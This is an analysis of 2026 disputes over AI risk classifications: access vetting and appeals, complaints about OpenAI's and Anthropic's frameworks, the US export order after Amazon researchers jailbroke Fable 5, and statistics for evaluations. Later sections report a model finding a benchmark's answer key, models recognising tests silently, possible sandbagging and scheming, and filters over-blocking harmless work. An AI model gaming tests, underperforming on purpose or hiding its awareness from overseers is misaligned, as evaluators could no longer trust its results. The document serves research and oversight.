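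Individuals need a government photo ID and a description of their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also have to attest to their own security controls. A testing firm that applies for Red Team Access needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without these can instead show that it has existed for a year, employs at least two certified testers, advertises its services and has done recent client work. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government. Independent researchers cannot apply for the tier that covers exploit development, however strong their record.

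Vetting can be fast. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Anthropic's filters blocked a researcher in the morning and that the company approved the researcher within three hours, under an earlier version of the programme. Approval seemed to depend on public work tied to a specific organisation, such as published research or named vulnerabilities. This is one person's experience, and someone new to the field would have less public work to show.

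Anthropic emails applicants a decision or a request for more information, but it does not promise to explain a rejection. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave general grounds for rejection, including the nature of an organisation's work, whether Anthropic can verify its identity, the legal environment in which it operates, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic describes no appeal, but a rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Stronger evidence may resolve a failed identity check, but an organisation can't easily change its country or its customers.

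### Reporting a block or appealing a ban

Filters can still block approved members' requests. In a September letter to one member, Anthropic (2026) said that members could submit a form about a suspected false positive and its team would review the block. It would not make exceptions for work it blocks even for approved members, such as developing ransomware. Ordinary users of Fable 5 can send feedback about a block. Anthropic uses this feedback to improve the filters but does not promise an individual review.

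Anthropic has a more formal process for closed accounts than for failed applications from security professionals, who can only apply again. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a banned user can log in and fill out an appeal form, and the company's Safeguards team can investigate the reason for the ban. Anthropic sets no deadline for its reply. OpenAI also accepts account appeals and, according to its *Why did I receive a warning about my account*, asks for account identifiers, context about the person's usage and the dates of any suspected break-in.

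Few appeals appear to succeed. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on the developer site DEV, reports that roughly 3.3% of appeals succeeded and about 0.12% of banned accounts were restored through appeal. If both figures are right, fewer than 4% of bans led to an appeal. The post is a secondary source. The low success rate could mean that most bans were correct or that the reviews were superficial.

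Scientists who apply for free usage credits get even less explanation. Anthropic's AI for Science programme includes a biosecurity assessment of each application, and Anthropic treats its decisions as "final and binding". It does not respond individually to rejected applicants because of the number of applications. A biologist may therefore never learn whether Anthropic thought her project weak or dangerous. She can still pay for the models on general sale.

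### Researchers who have access but cannot use it

A developer's approval may not be enough for an academic. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined 15 publicly documented routes by which academic and nonprofit researchers could get AI models or computing power as of 19 September 2026. It included the ten that offered advanced models or computing suited to AI, named these researchers as eligible, published their terms, and accepted applications then or in a later round. Six of the ten belonged to OpenAI or Anthropic, and the others to universities, a consortium and a US public agency. Two separate AI-assisted passes then coded each programme's documents on ten points, such as eligibility, duration and liability.

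Nine of the ten programmes stated who could apply, and five accepted only certain types of institution. Each pass found only three hidden requirements across all ten programmes, though Lavinda had expected many. The documents were vaguer about what happened after an award. Six did not state how long access would last. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program granted standard access for a year and high-risk access for about six months. In eight or nine programmes, depending on the pass, the terms did not make clear that a researcher could start her intended work without further action by her institution. This is one of the weaker results, because the two passes agreed on the code for only five programmes and the total includes unclear cases.

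Lavinda also documented her own case. She had a 25-seat workspace for her lab, but her university required a review even of free AI tools. She submitted a request limited to public or unrestricted research information, received an automatic ticket, and had no substantive reply after 18 days. No developer's appeal process could have fixed this, because the developer had already approved her access. Her single case doesn't show how common such delays are. Most of the ten programmes were American, and her ten points didn't include whether a programme gives rejected applicants reasons or an appeal.

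### Why an individual appeal leaves the classification alone

Suppose a virologist asks Fable 5 to help design an antiviral drug and the filter sends her request to Opus 5. If she reports the block, Anthropic's staff can check whether the filter followed its rules. In this case it did, because the rules restrict drug design. If the filter had made a mistake, they could correct it so that similar requests get through. Neither outcome would change Anthropic's finding that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon.

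Joining the Life Sciences Verification Program would not affect the finding either. It would mean that Anthropic trusts her with a model it still considers dangerous. To dispute the danger, she would have to show that Fable 5 poses little marginal risk across all potential users, and she would probably need the unrestricted model to test that. She would also need to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, rather than the Safeguards team, which handles blocks and bans.

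Keeping these decisions apart makes sense because a company can't reassess a whole model every time someone disputes a block, and it can learn little from one user's honesty about what other people would do. Many complaints together can help Anthropic find where a filter is too broad. But they come mostly from people with harmless purposes, so even thousands would be weak evidence about what the model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm.

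## What happened when outsiders said a model was rated too safe?

In 2026 a watchdog group, some independent readers of Anthropic's policy, and the US government each accused a developer of not being cautious enough. The watchdog and the readers relied on documents the companies had published, and nobody with authority ruled on their arguments. The government acted on evidence it did not publish, and Anthropic switched off two models worldwide within hours.

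### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but was applying that level anyway. The model's protections included safety training, automated monitoring and a trusted access programme, according to Fortune (2026).

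*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, that these protections were incomplete. The Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards on models with High cyber capability in case the model itself misbehaves, for example by deceiving its operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. Because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law.

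OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In its view, the extra safeguards apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its meaning in the system card. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, citing indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

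Critics disputed both OpenAI's reading of the rule and its finding about the model's autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the new model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

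OpenAI's position on autonomy is the weaker part of its defence. The company admits it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests while it develops better ones. When the evidence on cyber capability was inconclusive, it assumed the model might be dangerous and added protections, but it responded to inconclusive evidence on autonomy by concluding that the model fell short and leaving protections out. Both choices could be reasonable if the autonomy tests gave a clear result and the cyber tests did not, but an outsider would need the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning to judge that.

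Most challenges to a classification have no legal forum, but this complaint may have had one under SB 53, which allows penalties that could reach millions of dollars. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, as is usual for such offices, and the state does not appear to have announced any action since. The complaint led to a public explanation from OpenAI but no ruling on what the framework required.

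Encode and the Midas Project challenged OpenAI more directly in July, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quoted Calvin as saying an internal OpenAI model seemed to meet the criteria for Critical cyber capability. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have Critical-level safeguards before continuing. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, reached the same view from what he called a plain reading of the framework.

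This time the critics had a real attack as evidence, though they had not tested the model themselves. A real attack can reveal a capability that the developer's tests missed. But the Critical threshold refers to many well-defended systems, or to new strategies of attack, and one successful break-in does not easily establish either. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September, it cited its own tests, so the timing doesn't show whether the critics influenced the finding.

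### The missing risk discussion for Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced a dispute over when it had to publish its analysis of Claude Mythos Preview. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a new model changed its earlier risk analysis whenever it publicly deployed a model "significantly more capable" than those in its latest Risk Report. Anthropic published an analysis on 7 April, the day it announced Mythos Preview, but its launch partners appear to have had the model for weeks by then. Some independent readers of the policy argued that this early access counted as public deployment, which would mean the discussion came too late.

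The readers' best evidence was Anthropic's own system card, which seemed to treat the April release as triggering the duty to publish, even though the public still could not use the model. If giving the model to selected organisations in April was a public deployment, the readers saw no principled reason why giving it to the launch partners earlier was not. They also thought the small number of partners offered little reassurance. These companies run or supply much of the internet, so a model that behaved badly on their systems could do widespread damage.

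Anthropic does not appear to have answered this argument publicly, but another reader defended the company. The reader argued that "public deployment" most naturally means that an ordinary member of the public can use the model, and that on this reading Anthropic published its analysis before it had to. Anthropic may have written the passage in the system card when it still planned a general release, or copied it from an earlier card, and failed to notice what the passage implied.

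The defence is plausible, but it leaves a gap in the policy. Version 3.0 had rules for models that only staff used and for models on public release. If neither set of rules covered limited release to outside companies, Anthropic could have given a much more capable model to dozens of organisations without having to publish an analysis of its risks. That would be strange for a policy concerned with catastrophic harm, whichever reading its drafters intended.

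The argument also covered use inside Anthropic. The policy required a discussion within 30 days if the company determined that a model used internally posed "significant" risks beyond those of its public models. Staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the analysis appeared. Anthropic described the risk in one relevant category as very low but higher than for previous models. Whether that is a significant additional risk depends on whether one considers the size of the risk or the increase. The policy set no deadline for deciding this, so Anthropic could in principle have delayed the start of the 30-day period by taking longer to decide.

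In version 3.1, published on 2 April, Anthropic changed this wording to make the comparison with models already covered by a Risk Report instead of with its public models. The change did not address the complaint about Mythos Preview. If the 30-day period had started when staff first used the model, it had already run out.

The readers had no forum beyond an online discussion, and they disagreed among themselves. Even the person who made the case thought the timing itself mattered little for safety, but worried that a company unable to follow a simple publication rule might also fail when it has to make harder decisions under pressure. A single disputed deadline is fairly weak evidence for that, though the dispute did show that Anthropic had left some terms undefined.

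### A voluntary federal review

The US government had just chosen a voluntary approach when it intervened against Anthropic. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which set out a way for developers to have the government examine their most capable models before release. He was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) attributed this to reported objections from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser.

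According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. To determine which models the review would cover, they would also set the level at which a model became a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a framework under which developers could work with the government before release, with a 30-day review window.

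The order gave the government no power to stop a release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* noted that the order expressly disclaimed authority to require licensing or preclearance. Some lawyers still expected pressure to take part. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the scheme as voluntary in form but pointed to the substantial infrastructure supporting it, including the NSA's classified benchmarks.

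Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 a week later, on 9 June, before the framework was due. It gave trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for defensive work. Anthropic said the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. In thousands of hours of testing, no tester found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around safeguards across a wide range of harmful tasks.

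### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. This covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

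The government used an "is informed" letter. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that such a letter lets Commerce impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without first proposing a rule for public comment. It had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Nobody disputes that the researchers got past a safeguard, but the two sides disagreed about how much danger this revealed and how Anthropic had responded.

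Sacks, giving the government's side in public, said that a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. He described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and the order as a last resort. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also relayed an official's claim that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

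Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor vulnerabilities, that all of them were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release one, because every safeguard in the industry has a weakness of this kind.

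Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, thought these accounts could not both be true. His *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* contrasted Anthropic's claim that it saw only verbal evidence with Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused to fix the problem. But those two claims are compatible, since a company that considered the evidence thin might well refuse to withdraw its product. The claims about severity are harder to reconcile, and the government published nothing that would let outsiders check its claims.

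### What the jailbreak showed

Anthropic later gave a more detailed technical defence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It tested other models on the examples from Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

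Critics had used this marginal-risk argument against Anthropic over Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic had better evidence for it in June in one respect, because its test included the exploit demonstration. But Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the result, and its test covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. It did not settle the question that mattered for safety, which was whether the same technique could unlock harder tasks in which Fable 5 outperformed other models.

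Anthropic maintained that it could not, and the way the company sets its filters makes this more plausible. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin around the dangerous ones. A jailbreak can therefore get past a filter and still reach only work in this margin, such as routine checks of code for flaws. Anthropic said Amazon's technique was of this kind. It treats narrow jailbreaks that unlock a specific harmful task as more serious, and universal ones as the most serious.

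Many security specialists agreed with Anthropic that the technique was not alarming. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, published on 14 June. According to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*, the signatories argued that Anthropic's most capable models were good but not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the jailbreak had only enabled the sort of code review that defenders do every day. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June.

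Stamos did not claim that the underlying model was harmless. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he distinguished Fable 5 from Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, which he said could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack. He said Fable 5 could not find every security bug if given the whole Linux kernel, and that Amazon was not claiming it could. The letter's case for restoring Fable 5 was therefore stronger than its case for Mythos 5, although the signatories wanted the order lifted for both.

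The signatories were experienced, but most of them probably knew the jailbreak only from descriptions. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes one researcher who had reviewed the findings and said the Amazon team was asking the questions that normal defenders would ask. Her statement supports Anthropic's account more directly than the number of signatures does. Krikorian, who also opposed the shutdown, was inclined to believe the officials who had seen security briefings on what the models could do. Outsiders cannot rule out that those briefings contained something worse than Amazon's report.

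### Negotiation and return

Anthropic and the government settled the matter privately. The Deep Dive reported in *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* that talks on 15 June ended without an agreement. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new filter against the reported technique.

In a letter on 26 June quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the work had "yielded significant progress". He exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the model with fewer safeguards returned first. This makes sense if the government was concerned about who could use the models, because officials could know which organisations had Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

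Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments in exchange. Anthropic said that the new filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The settlement also affected programmers, because the filter blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

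The government never published a finding that the original safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, specialists in the department that issued the order disagreed with its implied view that the safeguards were poor. But this is Anthropic's summary of their view, published on the day it got its models back, and even strong safeguards can have one serious weakness.

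### A decision without a published standard

The government had overruled Anthropic's judgment that Fable 5 was safe enough for general use. It rejected the claim that the safeguards reduced the risk to the level of models already on sale, but did not dispute Anthropic's rating of the underlying model's cyber abilities, which the company called unmatched. To contest the decision, Anthropic would have needed to know what level of risk was too high, what the government had found, and who could reconsider the decision.

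Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not made public the order, its reasons or its legal basis, and that Commerce normally keeps such letters private. Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. Krikorian complained that there was no published threshold, no technical finding, no way to contest the order's scope and no independent review. He also wrote that the administration had told its AI testing unit to stop publishing while it carried out the order.

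Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as China and Russia. But the order restricted every foreign national, and the published letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce also relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

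Lawyers also doubted whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. A Fable 5 user sends a question and receives an answer but never gets the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Commerce had previously treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export rules, and Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions that companies had relied on. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it didn't already have that power.

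In the government's defense, Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least plausible, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might include instructions for a cyberattack. Commerce could also argue that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. *Harvard Law Review* thought this argument was a stretch, because the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the code from the program.

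No court decided between these views. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada and a product built on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. It dropped the case when access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records. One of its lawyers said that every company building on American AI would face the same threat of disruption until there were clear rules.

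The lack of reasons also made it harder to dismiss suspicions of favouritism. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. The government could have been hostile to Anthropic and still right about the jailbreak, but a published standard that applied to every developer would have let outsiders see whether the government was treating Anthropic differently.

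Anthropic did not object to government intervention as such. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks, with protection against arbitrary decisions. Defense One (2026) reported that the open letter's signatories similarly wanted a democratic rule-making process with input from industry and academia, transparent enforcement, and time for companies to fix problems.

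Speed is the main argument for the government's method. If Fable 5 really had given strangers access to a cyber weapon, weeks of public consultation would have been dangerous. That could justify switching a model off before hearing the developer's full case. But urgency is a poor reason to leave the standard unpublished after the emergency has passed, because officials could describe the severity of a jailbreak in general terms without revealing how it works.

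### The voluntary review since June

The review soon led to restrictions, although the executive order had created no power to impose them. On the day Anthropic received its partial exemption, another developer announced that it had previewed its next models to the government. At the government's request, it would release them first to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to Mayer Brown, the company called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. A developer might not have felt free to refuse after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

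Besides early access to models, Anthropic promised to let government partners test any model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, along with its safeguards, before release. Anthropic staff would work beside them. The company also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test new safeguards, provide computing power for government research and help develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry. These commitments should give officials better evidence than a secondhand report, but they don't specify what result would lead the government to object.

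Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft rates a technique by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were right. If the two sides had shared a scale in June, they would at least have been arguing about the same questions. However, the scale would not bind the government, and the companies writing it have models to sell.

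The federal standards remain largely hidden from outsiders. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), the executive order set a deadline of 1 August for the voluntary framework but classified the process for setting the cyber threshold. Secrecy has some justification, since publishing detailed tests could show attackers what to try and let developers train their models to pass. But it also means a researcher who thinks the government has cleared a dangerous model or blocked a safe one cannot compare the model with the threshold.

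CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, criticised the continuing confusion over American AI policy after Commerce lifted the order. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government intends to switch models on and off. Mayer Brown suggested a smaller step. Under its existing rules, Commerce could identify the technical features that concern it across all AI models and publish a control based on them. Developers would then know in advance which models might need a licence, and outsiders could dispute where the government had drawn the line.

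## What evidence could settle a dispute?

A published threshold would give a developer and its critics a definite standard to argue about, but they would still need evidence of whether a model crosses it. They would also need to address the same question. In the disputes over Mythos Preview and Fable 5, people often answered one question with evidence about another.

A full case for restricting a model must show that the model has a dangerous capability, that it adds marginal risk, that its safeguards would fail without the restriction, and that the restriction prevents more harm than it causes. A challenger who refutes any of these claims has a good argument for lifting the restriction. Someone who thinks a developer has under-classified a model usually needs to prove only that the model has the dangerous capability, though the developer may still defend the release on the other grounds.

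### Whether the model has the capability

A success in a fair test is much stronger evidence than a failure. If a model breaks into a well-defended browser once, it can do so under those conditions. If it fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions, weak tools or too little computing power.

In one set of cyber exercises, the UK's AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task and runs them with simple software so that it can compare models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. In its simulated network attacks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that models would do even better with more. Anyone who claims that a model lacks an ability should therefore show that they tried hard to draw it out. They should also show that they tested the version in dispute, since the newer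 version of Mythos Preview outperformed the first.

To avoid underestimating Mythos Preview's biological abilities, Anthropic tested a version without safeguards, provided search tools, rewrote prompts after failures, and reported the best automated scores from several stages of training. But the model did so well on many of the most objective tests that they could no longer measure its limits, so Anthropic relied more on judgment.

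More than a dozen experts rated, from 0 to 4, how much the model would help someone develop a catastrophic weapon. Anthropic treated a median of 2 or more as a meaningful sign that a model had reached its lower weapons threshold. For the higher threshold, it looked for a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts and no fewer than three. The median was 2 and nobody gave a 4. Since the median was on the lower cut-off, a slightly different panel might have produced a different result. Anthropic wrote that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes this threshold, and applied strong protections anyway.

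Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. The model may have seen the questions in training, or it may find the answers during the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. During a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the style of the questions that they came from a benchmark, worked out which one, found the answer key and used it. Its score then partly reflected its ability to find answer keys.

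Models that recognise tests are a harder problem, because they may behave better or perform worse than in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic research that looked for signs of this recognition in a model's internal activity. The signs appeared in about 26% of problems from a standard coding test and 16% of those from a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

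A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that AISI asked models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but mentioned being tested unprompted less often (2.3% against 11.0%). This makes it harder to detect deliberate underperformance by reading what a model writes. Anthropic had an AI model check 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 4.6 for deliberate underperformance. Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to underperform on purpose without ever saying so, but the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, doubted that anyone could count on this continuing.

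Vishwarupe and colleagues measure the problem as the difference between how often a behaviour occurs in tests and how often it occurs in ordinary use. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, below a safety limit of 10%. If the test setting suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 25%, which exceeds the limit. Repeating the test a thousand times would not reveal this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the rate in tests.

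A model's recognition that it is being tested does not by itself prove that the result is wrong. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an experiment in which adding or removing a model's written remarks about being tested had at most small effects on its answers. But in research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested made covert misbehaviour more common. A challenger therefore needs evidence that recognition changed the model's behaviour in the disputed test. This evidence matters most when a developer relies on a low score or good behaviour, since a model that completes an attack has shown that it can, whether or not it knew it was being tested.

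### What ten attempts can show

Even a well-designed test leaves a lot of doubt if the testers run it only a few times. AISI gave each model ten attempts at its simulated network attack. The first Mythos Preview and the public model GPT-5.5 each finished it 3 times, and the newer version of Mythos Preview finished it 6 times.

The usual method for calculating error bars assumes enough results for their average to follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that this method usually understates the uncertainty in small tests and recommended against it for fewer than a few hundred results. If a model fails all ten attempts, the method gives a margin of error of zero, as though the model could never succeed.

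An exact interval avoids this because it contains the true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the lower limit is 6.7%, the rate at which a model would succeed 3 or more times in only 2.5% of such tests. The upper limit is 65.2%, the rate at which it would succeed 3 or fewer times in only 2.5% of such tests. The other intervals below are calculated the same way.

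| Successes in 10 attempts | Exact 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 26% to 88% |

Bowyer and colleagues consider exact intervals somewhat too wide and prefer the Wilson interval. For 3 successes in 10, the Wilson interval is 11% to 60%, which would not change any of the conclusions here.

What these results prove depends on the wording of the threshold. If a policy restricts any model that can complete the attack, three successes are enough to restrict it, and the interval is irrelevant. If the policy restricts models that succeed at least half the time, neither 3 in 10 nor 6 in 10 proves which side of the threshold a model is on.

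Suppose a challenger argues that the newer Mythos Preview is no more dangerous than GPT-5.5. If both models had a true success rate of 45%, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 26% of the time. The results therefore neither refute nor support the challenger's claim, because they are compatible with both equal success rates and a very large difference. If the true rates were 60% and 30%, testers would need about 42 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could learn more from each attempt by counting how many of the 32 steps the model completed.

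Small tests are especially poor evidence that a model is safe. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%, and even a low rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. At a 5% success rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

These intervals also account only for chance variation between attempts. Even a thousand attempts on AISI's undefended network would not have shown how often the model could break into a well-defended company.

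### Whether the model adds marginal risk

Evidence of marginal risk has to compare the model with what people could otherwise use, and the choice of comparison can decide the result. In its biology tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured the model's help against tools available in 2023. A model could help far more than those tools but only slightly more than other models on sale in 2026. A challenger who proved this about Mythos Preview would have an argument against the restriction, but would not have refuted Anthropic's finding about the capability.

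It is also useful to keep an old baseline. If developers compare each model only with the latest alternatives, every release may seem to add very little danger, even though the danger grows a great deal over several years. Developers can use a fixed baseline to measure the total change and a current one to judge what restricting this particular model would achieve.

The most direct way to measure how much a model helps people is to give it to some and not to others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks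 that together represented the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Too few people succeeded for the trial to show that AI did not help. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

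The team planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference even if AI doubled a novice's odds of success.

Hong and colleagues then combined the evidence from all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit and slight harm, but under their model, the probability of some benefit was about 85%. The AI group also did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group.

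Someone contesting a restriction could fairly cite the trial as evidence that the models of 2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists, even though such models beat experts on some written tests. The trial is also a reason to doubt that a high test score alone proves real danger. But it cannot show that the models gave no help, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and newer models may help more. However, the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

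A larger trial might still not settle a dispute over classification. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, which leaves unclear whether making success 1.4 times as likely would count.

### Whether the safeguards hold

Testers need a version of the model without safeguards to measure its capability, and the version customers use to measure the safeguards. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* pointed out that a score for Fable 5 without its filters describes a model the public cannot use, and that Anthropic can change the filters at any time, including after a test. Test results should therefore state the version and settings tested, and a challenger should check that the results still apply.

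The most informative tests would give skilled attackers a realistic amount of time and set them harmful tasks at which the model outperforms other public models. Failing to find a jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists, because the next attacker may try something different. A successful jailbreak is also weak evidence of danger if it unlocks only work that other public models can already do, which was Anthropic's defence after Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards.

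A challenger who says safeguards block too much harmless work needs false-positive rates, but developers' published figures can be easy to misread. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* noted that this left the false-positive rate unclear.

The filters' average trigger rate doesn't show what share of the interrupted sessions were harmless. Suppose that 100 sessions in a million are harmful and that the filters trigger in 50,000. Even if they catch all 100 harmful sessions, the other 49,900 interrupted sessions are harmless. That is only about 5% of all harmless sessions, but it is 99.8% of the interrupted ones. The average also hides differences between fields. Programmers could go all day without a block while biologists could barely use the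 model.

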